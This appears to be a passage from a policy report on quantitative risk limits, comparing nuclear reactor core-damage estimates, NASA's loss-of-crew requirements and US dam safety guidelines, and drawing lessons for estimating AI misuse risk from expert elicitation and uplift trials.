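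All three estimates would pass if the median counted instead of the mean. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that NRC staff considered using both the mean and the 90th percentile for license changes, but settled on the mean alone. The estimate in the middle row has a 90th percentile of 14 in 100,000, so it would fail if both counted. A rule based on the mean also rewards overconfidence, because analysts who understate the uncertainty, as the Reactor Safety Study's analysts did, get a lower mean.

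A guideline can work with less accurate estimates if the reviewer can see where the error comes from. If most of the spread in the bottom row comes from uncertainty about earthquakes, the reviewer can approve the reactor on condition that the company strengthens the building. But Siu and colleagues found that recent US applications typically did not quantify the spread. In most of the 1980s studies that did, the 95th percentile was roughly ten or more times the 5th. A ratio of ten puts the 95th percentile at only about three times the median, but these ranges cover uncertain inputs, such as pump failure rates, and leave out doubts about the model and accidents the studies omitted.

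### Reactor estimates and the accident record

The obvious way to check a risk estimate is to count accidents. Siu and colleagues collected estimates for 61 US reactors, which ranged from 0.4 to 10 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years and averaged about 5. Conventional water-cooled reactors in the US had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. That is 26 per 100,000, five times the average estimate.

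One accident is weak evidence, however, because even if the true frequency were 5 in 100,000, there would be a 17 percent chance of at least one accident in that time. Siu and colleagues estimate from the US record alone that the true frequency is between about 1 and 80 in 100,000. That range includes both the average estimate and values far above the limit of 10 in 100,000.

The worldwide accident record is longer but harder to interpret. One published count has six core-damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years: Fermi 1 in Michigan, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. If every reactor had the average core-damage risk estimated for US reactors, the chance of six or more accidents would be about 1 in 7,000. But one tsunami caused all three accidents at Fukushima. Counting them as a single event leaves four, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 125. Other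 published counts range from three to 11, depending on which reactors and accidents they include.

Either way, so many accidents would be surprising if reactors worldwide had been as safe as the US estimates suggest. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, reports that studies of this kind have almost universally found that PRA "dramatically underestimates" the risk. Siu and colleagues object that these studies treat all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl had a different design from US plants, and the estimates differ twentyfold even among US reactors of one type. Companies have also improved their plants since the accidents.

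This is a good reason not to judge one plant by the world average, but it doesn't show that the plant's own estimate is right. The estimates have also changed for reasons unrelated to safety. In the mid-1990s, they implied about a 1 percent chance per year of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States. By 2016 that figure had fallen by about half, which Siu and colleagues attribute partly to better plants and partly to better models.

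Experience supports the calculation's component failure rates better than its treatment of how failures combine. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to compare assumed failure rates with actual ones, and NRC studies found them generally consistent. But *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that the calculation cannot account for links between the event that starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it, and therefore usually gives too low a result. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that very large nuclear losses had occurred more often than PRA suggested.

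### The hazard missing from the Fukushima estimate

Before the 2011 accident, the Fukushima plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated a core damage frequency of about 1 in a million per reactor-year at full power. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, this figure covered only accidents that began inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. TEPCO also analyzed each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without power could get it from its neighbor. After the tsunami, Units 1, 2 and 3 could not get power from their neighbors, and all three cores melted.

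TEPCO's estimate was 100 times below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the estimate was a median, the 95th percentile would have had to be almost 150 times the median for the mean to exceed the limit. No reasonable range for the failure rates of pumps and generators would have been that wide. Because the tsunami was not in the model, the analysts could have described the model's uncertainty honestly and the estimate would still have met the limit easily.

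*PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016), a review by NRC staff, found that risk analysts had generally discounted external floods before Fukushima. It also showed how hard it is to model recovery when several reactors are in trouble. Trucks with mobile power supplies began arriving about six hours after the plant lost power, but workers did not get the first one connected and running until the next afternoon. Minutes later, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment that was supplying Unit 2. Adding a tsunami to the old model would not have captured this, because the model treated each reactor separately.

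### Attempts to estimate AI risk

Researchers have recently applied similar methods to AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early attempt to turn test scores into risk estimates. The most detailed recent study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

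Each model calculates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using historical data and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two public tests, one of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

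For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants give figures, discuss their disagreements and then revise. Because experts' time is scarce, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement also grew as the hacking tasks got harder. This is a serious problem for a limit because multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack each have a 95th percentile ten times the median. If the errors are independent, the 95th percentile of the product is about 54 times its median.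 Even if the median estimate were ten times below a limit, the mean would exceed it.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that critics could pinpoint where they disagree. One weakness is that several of the attacks depend on social engineering (manipulating people), which neither test measures. The researchers had to assume that an AI's skill at hacking tasks gives some indication of how much it would help with social engineering.

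Other studies ask experts about much broader risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts in 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years, under two scenarios. These distributions show uncertainty that a single figure would hide. But the estimates concern AI in general, so a regulator could more easily use them to set priorities than to judge a particular model.

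Expert opinion varies most on the worst outcomes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, while the mean was 16.2 percent. Whether the risk exceeded a 10 percent limit would therefore depend on which figure a regulator used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent when the organizers of a Harvard event put a similar question to their audience, but that audience chose to attend and doesn't represent expert opinion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts also disagree about the narrower question of how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

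Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, can replace some of this judgment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports what it calls the largest and longest randomized trial of novices doing complex biology in a real laboratory. Novices with language models got further through the procedures but were no more likely to finish in the time allowed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better.

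The trial suggests that written tests can exaggerate how much AI helps in a laboratory, so a risk model based on such tests might overestimate the risk. The result applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of what trained biologists could do with today's models.

Computer-based trials are easier to run but leave out the hands-on lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one with 57 novices. Ten with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Groups this small would probably miss the slight increases that a strict risk limit might forbid.

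Trials cannot show how many people will attempt an attack, or test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Fukushima's analysts knew that tsunamis could happen, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot list all the relevant events for frontier AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without such a list.

### Comparing options

People who doubt absolute risk estimates often still trust comparisons between them. Siu and colleagues defend this view for reactors. When the NRC assesses a change to a plant, analysts calculate the risk before and after with the same model, so many of the model's errors affect both figures equally. The difference between the two figures is therefore less sensitive to those errors than either figure alone.

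The same can be true for AI. A developer doesn't need to know how many AI-aided attacks there will be to tell that a safeguard that stops 90 percent of them is better than one that stops half. Murray and colleagues offer their results mainly for such comparisons. For example, they found that AI helped attackers more with breaking in, running malicious code and causing damage than with the other stages of an attack, although the results varied widely within each stage.

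Comparisons between risk estimates become unreliable when the estimates have different sources of error. Suppose a developer has money to reduce only one danger, and its median risk estimate for cyberattacks is three times its median for biological weapons. Each estimate has a 95th percentile ten times its median. If the errors are fully shared, cyberattacks are certainly the larger risk. If the errors are independent, there is a 29 percent chance that biological weapons are the larger risk.

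Estimates of how much riskier a stronger AI model is than a weaker one can also be wrong. In the cyberattack study, the estimates of total risk from language models used in place of experts were lower than the human experts' estimates, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. At least one group's error therefore changed with task difficulty, so it would not cancel out when comparing models. A regulator who relied on the language models' estimates would see a smaller rise in risk from one generation of AI to the next than one who relied on the human experts' estimates.

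A comparison also can't show whether the better option is safe enough. If a reactor model underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, an estimated increase of 3 in a million is really 30 in a million, which is larger than the NRC would normally consider. Deciding whether to release an AI model raises the same problem. Keeping the model private will almost always look safer than releasing it. To justify a release, a developer therefore has to argue that the added risk is small enough or that the benefits outweigh it, and both arguments depend on the size of the risk.

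### When a poor number is only guidance

Supporters of binding limits can reply that a bad estimate does harm even when it isn't binding. An official who sees a very low number may stop looking for problems, and a company can cite it as a reason to change nothing. Japan's reactors show how this could happen.

In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of how often core-damage accidents would occur at 11 Japanese reactors and at similar US reactors. They looked only at accidents that begin inside the plant during normal operation, and left out internal flooding where they could. The Japanese estimates averaged 2.5 accidents per million reactor-years, and the US estimates averaged 24. If regulators had set a binding limit of 10 per million reactor-years, every Japanese reactor would have met it, but more than half of the US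 ones would have exceeded it.

The researchers don't believe that the Japanese plants are ten times safer. Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by a factor of ten. An earlier assessment found that the extra safety facility Japan required after Fukushima only halves the estimated risk. Many Japanese risk estimates are higher now than in 2004, even though the plants have added safety equipment since, which suggests that the earlier models underestimated the risk.

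Narukawa and colleagues warn that if an assessment underestimates risk, people may use the low figure to justify the status quo instead of looking for improvements. This can happen whether the figure is guidance or a legal test, because even a reviewer who is free to disregard it needs a reason to doubt it. In this case, the comparison with US plants gave reviewers a reason, but a regulator with a single estimate for a new AI model would have nothing to compare it with.

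Guidance therefore helps most when the estimate is visibly uncertain or slightly too high, because a reviewer can investigate instead of refusing automatically. If the estimate is far too low and nobody knows it, the public depends on protections that the regulator requires regardless of the number. At Fukushima, TEPCO's estimate had left out the tsunami, but Unit 5 still got electricity from a working generator at Unit 6.

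## NASA's loss-of-crew requirements

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to build spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Both contracts required that the estimated chance of a mission killing or permanently disabling a crew member be no higher than 1 in 270. Engineers calculate this figure, the loss-of-crew probability, with a probabilistic risk assessment much like those done for nuclear reactors. According to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*, this was the first program that NASA would judge against a loss-of-crew requirement. NASA officials treated the limit as one factor among several, although a limit in a contract resembles risk-based regulation, and by 2018 they were planning to apply it in four different ways.

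### The Space Shuttle's changing odds

NASA had good reason to be wary of such estimates. Before the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, models put the chance of losing its crew at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. The Space Review's *Recalculating risk* describes a 2017 speech in which Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, recalled these figures. After engineers updated the models with flight data, they concluded that the risk on the first flight had been 1 in 12, roughly 40 to 400 times the early estimates. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA's estimate was 1 in 90.

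The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 500 on every flight, the chance of losing two or more crews would have been about 3 percent. The later estimates are easier to believe, but the analysts who made them already knew how the Shuttle could fail, an advantage nobody has with a new spacecraft. Because the risk fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, a limit suited to the hundredth flight might have ruled out the first.

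Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, trace such gaps to accidents that analysts never identified or underestimated. Many of these accidents involve management failings or unexpected interactions between parts. In 1986, hot gas leaking past a seal damaged Challenger's fuel tank. In 2003, Columbia broke up because foam from its tank had punctured a wing.

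### A minimum, and then as safe as practicable

Dezfuli and colleagues explain that NASA considers a spacecraft adequately safe if it meets a minimum level of safety and is also as safe as reasonably practicable. It meets the second condition when any further safety improvement would require a disproportionate amount of money or time, or a disproportionate loss of performance.

Suppose the minimum is 1 in 270 and a company's design is at 1 in 400. Its engineers find that an extra valve would lower the risk to 1 in 420 and add little cost or weight. Under a simple numeric limit, the company has no reason to add the valve. Under NASA's approach it should, because the duty to make such improvements continues after a design meets the minimum. A design at 1 in 200 would still fail, even if every remaining improvement were prohibitively expensive.

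The minimum can also rise over time. NASA sets a threshold for a spacecraft's early flights and a stricter goal for the long term. The program has to keep improving the spacecraft until it meets the goal, but NASA's rules don't specify how quickly.

Dezfuli and colleagues suggest an allowance for accidents that the risk assessment misses. If the minimum safety level is 1 loss in 150 flights, or 6.7 per 1,000, and experience with earlier spacecraft suggests that missed accidents add 3 per 1,000, then the calculated risk may be at most 3.7 per 1,000, or about 1 in 270. NASA derived its own 1 in 270 differently. In 2014 it was still studying how to set such an allowance. For the Shuttle's first flight, missed accidents added about 81 per 1,000 to even the most pessimistic early estimate, so an accurate allowance would have prevented the launch.

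NASA chooses between competing designs through a process called risk-informed decision-making. Analysts estimate how each design would perform on safety, cost, schedule and technical capability. An official then weighs the trade-offs and must give safety more weight than any of the other three. As with the NRC's five principles, no formula sets the exact weights. Unlike the NRC, however, NASA is also the customer, so the agency that needs the spacecraft to fly employs the officials who judge whether it is safe enough.

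### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270

The 1 in 270 figure came from Constellation, a canceled NASA program to replace the Shuttle. Bergin's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* traces the figure's history using the minutes of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA. Constellation's first goal was 1 in 1,000, roughly ten times better than the Shuttle. When engineers studied the hazards, particularly small meteoroids and debris in orbit, they found this goal impossible and settled on 1 in 270. NASA then gave the commercial companies the same number "to keep an even playing field." The figure reflected what engineers thought an earlier design could achieve, unlike the NRC's health objectives.

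The requirement applies to a 210-day mission, including launch and return, according to SpaceNews. The length matters because debris can hit the spacecraft on any day it is docked at the station.

NASA also set separate limits on the risk of the ascent and the return to Earth. In an interview with Boing Boing (2011), program manager Ed Mango said each limit was 1 in 500. He didn't want a company to argue that an excellent ascent allowed it to protect the crew less on the way down. The NRC's advisers had made a similar argument for separate targets for preventing core damage and containing it.

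Other published versions of these limits are stricter. The newsletter 1517 gives a requirement of 1 in 1,000 for each phase, while NASA's 2017 revision of the program's requirements sets a single limit of 1 in 500 for both phases combined. Both versions allow a total of 2 losses per 1,000 missions. Mango's limits add up to 4, which is more than the 3.7 that the overall requirement permits. A spacecraft that exactly met both of his limits would therefore have failed the overall requirement, even with no risk in orbit.

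The combined limit permits the trade that Mango wanted to prevent. A company that got its ascent risk down to 1 in 2,000 could accept a risk of 1 in 667 for the return. But the 2017 requirements also limit such trades through fixed rules on backups. For example, the systems that guide and control the spacecraft during descent must generally withstand any two failures, or one failure if the backup is of a different kind.

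Emergency equipment, such as the system that pulls the crew away from a failing rocket, counts toward the loss-of-crew estimate, but a company can't use it in place of a required backup. NASA can still grant exceptions, for instance when analysts can quantify the added risk with enough confidence.

### Designing against debris

Debris and small meteoroids were the largest contributor to the calculated risk for both companies' spacecraft, according to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017*. In 2014 NASA updated its debris model to cover more orbits and sizes of debris and to account for the density of each piece. This made the requirement harder to meet, although the spacecraft had not changed.

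NASA then revised the loss-of-crew value to measure how well the design itself withstood debris, according to the change record in its *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015). The companies now had to reach 1 in 200 without help from the station, such as inspections of the heat shield. NASA committed to making up the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270 through inspections, a better choice of docking port or shorter stays. These measures would have to cut losses by about a quarter, from 5 per 1,000 missions to 3.7. The safety panel cautioned that some of them, such as inspections by spacewalkers, carried their own risks.

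*ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (Bergin, 2017) reported that both companies' estimates were still somewhat worse than NASA's targets in mid-2017. The panel's annual report, published in January 2018, warned that neither company seemed likely to achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. *Safety Panel Raises Concerns about SpaceX Falcon 9 Pressure Vessel* quotes the report's further warning that both would struggle to reach 1 in 200 overall without the station's help.

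The panel did not want NASA to treat these numbers as exact. One of its members noted that a current estimate of 1 in 300 could be anywhere from 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200. At 1 in 140, the spacecraft would fail every limit NASA had set, while at 1 in 1,200 it would be more than four times safer than the contract required.

The requirement still led to better spacecraft. Both companies added shielding against debris. Lisa Colloredo, the program's deputy manager, told a NASA advisory committee in November 2017 that they had also strengthened the heat protection and done more parachute tests. She said the requirement had "served its purpose" by drawing attention to the largest sources of risk. She expected both companies to meet it or come close enough for NASA to accept a variance.

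These changes are good evidence for using a number, even an uncertain one. Engineers could calculate how much each layer of shielding reduced the risk and compare that reduction with the benefit of other changes. They could also keep working toward a target instead of stopping when the protection seemed reasonable. But a company that wants a better score will concentrate on hazards in the model, and the model covers debris much better than unforeseen mistakes.

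### Four ways to apply one requirement

GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit for Congress, found that different NASA officials planned to use different limits and calculations. The table's last column shows whether each official would count protective measures during the mission, such as inspections at the station.

| Who would assess the spacecraft | Limit | Debris model | Protective measures counted? |
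|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

A spacecraft could therefore fail to meet the program office's limit and still pass the agency's review. Boeing could also meet the program office's limit of 1 in 270 with the old debris model and then fail to meet the agency's limit of 1 in 150 with the new one.

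The contracts set the same loss-of-crew limit for both companies but used different debris models to calculate the risk. A shared limit treats companies equally only if they also use the same method, as they do in the Netherlands, where the software is compulsory.

NASA officials also disagreed about what should happen if a spacecraft failed to meet the loss-of-crew requirement. A May 2011 safety memo set the 1 in 150 limit and said that exceeding it would start a review of whether to terminate the program. The program manager repeatedly told GAO that the metric worked best as a design tool. In its reply to the audit, NASA said that a spacecraft that did not meet the 1 in 270 requirement would need a waiver. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Again Warns of More Commercial Crew Delays* reports that NASA conceded that having different values in several documents could be confusing.

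This flexibility worried GAO because the program's chief safety officer would exercise it. That officer had to manage safety within the program's budget and schedule while also acting as its independent safety check. The program was under considerable schedule pressure because NASA had seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft only until November 2019 and no American spacecraft was ready to replace it. After the audit, NASA gave the two roles to different people.

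According to GAO, the program documented that Boeing met its contract's loss-of-crew requirement in August 2019 and that SpaceX did so in March 2020. For the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, in May 2020, NASA calculated a risk of 1 in 276. That was about 2 percent lower than 1 in 270, a tiny margin given how uncertain these estimates are.

The 1 in 276 figure also counted inspections at the station, although the contracting officer had told GAO in 2018 that the contract excluded them. The figure was for a test flight, so it doesn't establish the risk of a 210-day mission. NASA certified Crew Dragon for regular flights in November 2020.

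### Gerstenmaier's objection

In his 2017 speech, Gerstenmaier argued that the loss-of-crew metric was good for comparing designs but not for measuring absolute risk, partly because a company could improve the number without making the spacecraft safer. Adding a backup gives the estimate "a nice bump," he said, but it also makes the spacecraft more complex, and the parts may interact and cause a failure nobody has foreseen.

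This is a strong objection, but it also applies to comparisons. If the model leaves out the ways a backup could cause trouble, it will overstate how much safer the backup makes the design.

Gerstenmaier also argued that a spacecraft rated at 1 in 75 could be safer than one rated at 1 in 100 if the second estimate was much more uncertain. But NASA's requirement, like the NRC's guidelines, uses the mean, which already reflects the uncertainty that analysts have quantified. His argument would still hold if, say, the second spacecraft had a new engine and the analysts had not allowed for its unfamiliar faults.

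He admitted that he had no better absolute measure, and NASA kept the requirement, which the article gives as 1 in 275. He also urged engineers to learn from close calls and not to treat a spacecraft as routine after a set number of flights. Both are ways to find accidents the estimate has missed.

### Starliner's empty return

NASA recorded that Boeing's spacecraft, Starliner, met the loss-of-crew requirement, but Starliner still had problems in flight. In December 2019, four months after NASA recorded this, a wrongly set clock kept it from reaching the station on its first uncrewed flight. On its first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, helium leaked from the propulsion system and several thrusters failed as it approached the station.

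In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its two astronauts and return them on a Crew Dragon. It said the uncertainty and lack of agreement among its experts did not meet its safety requirements for human spaceflight. An official relying on the 2019 finding would have had no reason to keep the astronauts off Starliner. A new estimate would have required the probability that the thrusters would fail on the way home, which the engineers could not establish.

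NASA did not need a precise estimate, though, because Crew Dragon could also bring the astronauts home. Officials only had to decide which spacecraft was safer, the kind of comparison Gerstenmaier favored. Without Crew Dragon, they would have had to judge whether Starliner was safe enough in absolute terms or leave the astronauts at the station without a normal ride home.

Starliner landed safely that September, but a safe landing would have been very likely even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 20, far above the contract limit. The landing therefore doesn't show that NASA was too cautious.

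The problems also delayed NASA's certification of Starliner. In August 2025, NASA officials told GAO that they planned to hold the certification review in early 2026 and would then document what they had learned from using the loss-of-crew requirement. GAO had recommended seven years earlier that they record these lessons. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* describes a later audit in which NASA's inspector general warned that it was unclear when Starliner would carry astronauts again.

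### Risk decisions for Artemis

NASA faced a similar choice in 2017, when it considered putting astronauts on the first flight of the new rocket and Orion capsule for Artemis, its program to return people to the Moon. According to the safety panel's report, NASA found this technically feasible but decided it would add significant risk, partly because Orion's heat shield had never had a full test in flight. Orion flew without a crew in 2022, and its heat shield lost charred material in ways engineers had not expected.

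For the second flight, which would carry a crew, planners had to weigh the risk from debris against other risks. Staying in low orbit would let the astronauts test the life-support system while they could still get home quickly, but would expose them to more debris. Reducing the debris risk alone would have meant sending them away from Earth sooner.

Official loss-of-crew figures for Artemis are harder to establish than those for station flights. The headline of a 1517 newsletter post about the program used the figure 1 in 30, which is weak evidence of NASA's limit. If that is the limit for a lunar mission, it is nine times the risk that the station contracts allow.

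NASA's approach allows a higher risk limit for a more valuable mission. Everett, Dezfuli and Youngblood (2022), in *Modernizing NASA’s Space Flight Safety and Mission Success (S&MS) Assurance Framework*, argue that the minimum level of safety should depend on what a mission is worth. They add that this minimum could be non-numerical, such as a requirement that the mission be at least as safe as earlier ones of the same type.

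US launch regulations set a firmer limit for people on the ground. They cap the risk of death for any member of the public at 1 in a million per launch, regardless of how valuable the mission is. A less firm limit is easier to defend for astronauts, who choose to fly and know something about the danger, than for bystanders.

NASA's newer guidance relies less on fixed technical requirements. In *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which NASA sets an acceptable level of risk for each mission. The spacecraft's builder must then present a structured argument, with evidence, that the mission stays within that level. They note that demonstrating the level of safety directly would require flying a very large number of equivalent missions.

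Gaps in evidence weaken a builder's argument, and the inspector general found such gaps for the Artemis lunar landers in a 2026 report, summarized in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS*. One concern was that the uncrewed demonstration flights would not test the landers the way they will later fly. A lander could pass such a test and still have faults in the systems or maneuvers that the test left out.

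The inspector general also questioned whether astronauts could take manual control of SpaceX's lander, Starship. NASA requires manual control as part of its strategy for crew survival, but according to ArcaMax, NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets the intent of the requirement. Crew Dragon received a waiver from the manual control requirement and docks at the station automatically. Starliner kept manual control, and its astronauts used it when the thrusters failed in 2024.

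## Tolerable risk guidelines for US dams

The federal agencies responsible for dams look after hundreds of existing structures and can't repair them all at once. They compare each dam's estimated risk with a tolerable risk guideline, a published risk level that helps them judge how urgently to act.

In the western United States, the Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) has its own dams for flood control, navigation and hydropower. Both agencies therefore apply their guidelines mainly to themselves. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams that others own.

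### Where the line falls

All three agencies start from a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. The more people a failure would kill, the lower the acceptable chance. The table shows the thresholds in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022).

| Deaths if the dam fails | Yearly chance of failure at the line | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
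| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The line stops falling at 1 in a million because the bureau doesn't want dams in much worse condition to compete for money with dams that are already very unlikely to fail. As a result, a dam that threatens 10,000 people can have ten times the expected deaths of one that threatens 1,000 and still meet the guideline. The bureau partly makes up for this by expecting its engineers to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

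The bureau says it uses the same basic thresholds as the other federal agencies, but the agencies treat results above them differently. For the bureau, such a result strengthens the case for reducing the risk or studying it further. USACE's *Safety of Dams* (2014) and FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 3, Risk Assessment* (2016) describe a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or more as "unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances." Both documents apply the same figure to the yearly risk of death for the person most exposed.

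The bureau justifies its 1 in 10,000 guideline by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying in a given year, which is about 90 times higher. But that average includes the very old. A schoolchild's yearly risk of death is around 1 in 10,000, so a dam that just meets the guideline could roughly double it if a failure were certain to kill the child. The bureau's figure is also 200 times the NRC's objective for prompt death near a reactor and 100 times the binding Dutch limit around hazardous sites.

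### What a life is worth below the line

Even when a dam meets the guideline, the agencies want its risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, the test NASA uses for spacecraft. FERC recommends calculating the ratio of the cost of saving a life to the value that federal agencies place on one, but doesn't require any particular result. For that value, it cites a Department of Transportation figure of $9.2 million. Australian guidance that FERC describes treats spending up to about ten times this value per life saved as generally reasonable for dams whose risks are just below the guideline.

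Suppose a $20 million repair would cut a dam's expected deaths from 0.0009 to 0.0001 per year for 50 years. The repair would save 0.04 lives, at $500 million per life. That is more than 50 times the federal value of a statistical life, so the owner could reasonably decline unless the repair also protected a lot of property.

Now suppose the same repair would lower a more dangerous dam's risk from 0.01 to 0.001. It would save 0.45 lives at about $44 million each, still almost five times the federal value. An ordinary cost-benefit test that counted only deaths would reject this repair too, but FERC wants owners to bring risks above the line down to it regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. FERC justifies this by equity, the principle that people shouldn't have to bear a very high risk because protecting them is expensive.

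### Assessing one dam

The bureau's engineers begin by listing potential failure modes, the ways in which the dam could release its reservoir. They write each one as a story that leads from normal operation to a breach. They then divide the story into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For an invented earth dam, one failure mode might look like this:

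| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The reservoir reaches a critical level during the year. | 0.1 |
| Seeping water starts to carry soil out of the dam's base. | 0.01 |
| Nothing downstream traps the soil. | 0.5 |
| The cavity stays open and widens. | 0.8 |
| The crew fails to stop it, and the dam breaches. | 0.5 |

Multiplying the five figures gives 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 per year.

Specialists use published methods to estimate the chances of floods and earthquakes beforehand. The team estimates the likelihood of most other steps using expert judgment. Members usually start from even odds or from how often something similar has happened, list reasons why the step is more or less likely at this dam, and adjust the figure. A facilitator challenges unreasonable estimates and can stop the session if the team keeps misreading the evidence.

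The team also estimates how many people would die. The bureau's usual method estimates the death rate from the flood's severity and the warning time, using data from about 60 past floods. None of those floods quickly inundated a very large city, so analysts sometimes use computer simulations as well.

Suppose the erosion failure would kill 20 people, which gives 0.004 expected deaths per year. The team also finds a 1 in 100,000 annual chance that a flood overtops the dam and kills 50, and a 2 in 100,000 annual chance that an earthquake destroys it and kills 25. Each adds 0.0005 expected deaths per year. The dam's total annual failure probability is 2.3 in 10,000, and its expected deaths are 0.005 per year. The dam is above the line on the bureau's chart, which plots the chance of failure against lives lost.

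The team then has to argue for a decision in a written dam safety case, which reconciles the risk estimate with the dam's design, construction, condition and past performance. The case also covers the team's confidence, which depends on how likely new information is to change its assessment. If confidence is low, the team might recommend drilling into the foundation before anyone designs a repair. The team can also argue against acting now on a dam above the line, or for acting on one below it.

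An advisory team reviews the recommendation, and managers decide whether to accept it. The bureau wants the engineers' case to be "definitive, rather than balanced," because they are proposing a decision instead of summarizing the evidence. That makes the recommendation clear, but managers depend on the reviewers to notice what the engineers left out.

The Bureau of Reclamation thinks that errors of a factor of two or three should have little effect on its decisions, since the numbers are only one part of the case. But larger errors are possible. If the invented team's estimates for the last four steps were each double the true value, its estimate of the erosion risk would be 16 times too high. The true risk would be 1 in 80,000 per year, and the dam's total failure probability would be well below 1 in 10,000 per year. Under a binding limit of 1 in 10,000, the agency would have had to repair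 a dam that already met the limit.

### Two dams with the same expected deaths

After making the case for action, the team gives the dam one of five priority ratings: immediate, urgent, high, moderate or low. The rating depends on more than expected deaths. Consider two more invented dams:

| | First dam | Second dam |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it fails | 10 | 1,000 |
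| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Main danger | Erosion at normal water levels | An extremely rare flood |

Both dams have ten times the expected deaths that the guideline allows. But the bureau gives more urgent ratings to dams that could fail under normal or fairly common conditions, so a team might rate the first dam "urgent" and the second "high." If engineers saw signs that the first was already starting to fail, they could rate it "immediate."

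The ratings also affect the interim measures taken while the dams wait for repair. These include updating evacuation plans, watching the dam more closely, stockpiling emergency materials, making temporary repairs and lowering the reservoir. The bureau thinks these measures may be less urgent for a dam like the second one, which is over the line only because so many people live below it.

If both repairs take ten years, the first dam has about a 1 percent chance of failing in the meantime and the second a 0.01 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 in each case, so treating the first dam as more urgent needs another justification. One is fairness, because each person below the first dam may face up to 100 times the risk of someone below the second. Engineers may also be more confident about erosion they can monitor than about a flood nobody has seen.

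However, USACE and FERC note that society is more averse to one accident with many deaths than to many small accidents with the same total. The bureau allows for this when it sets the line by requiring a dam whose failure would kill more people to be much less likely to fail. It gives the possible death toll less weight when it decides which dams need protection right away.

### Spending a fixed budget

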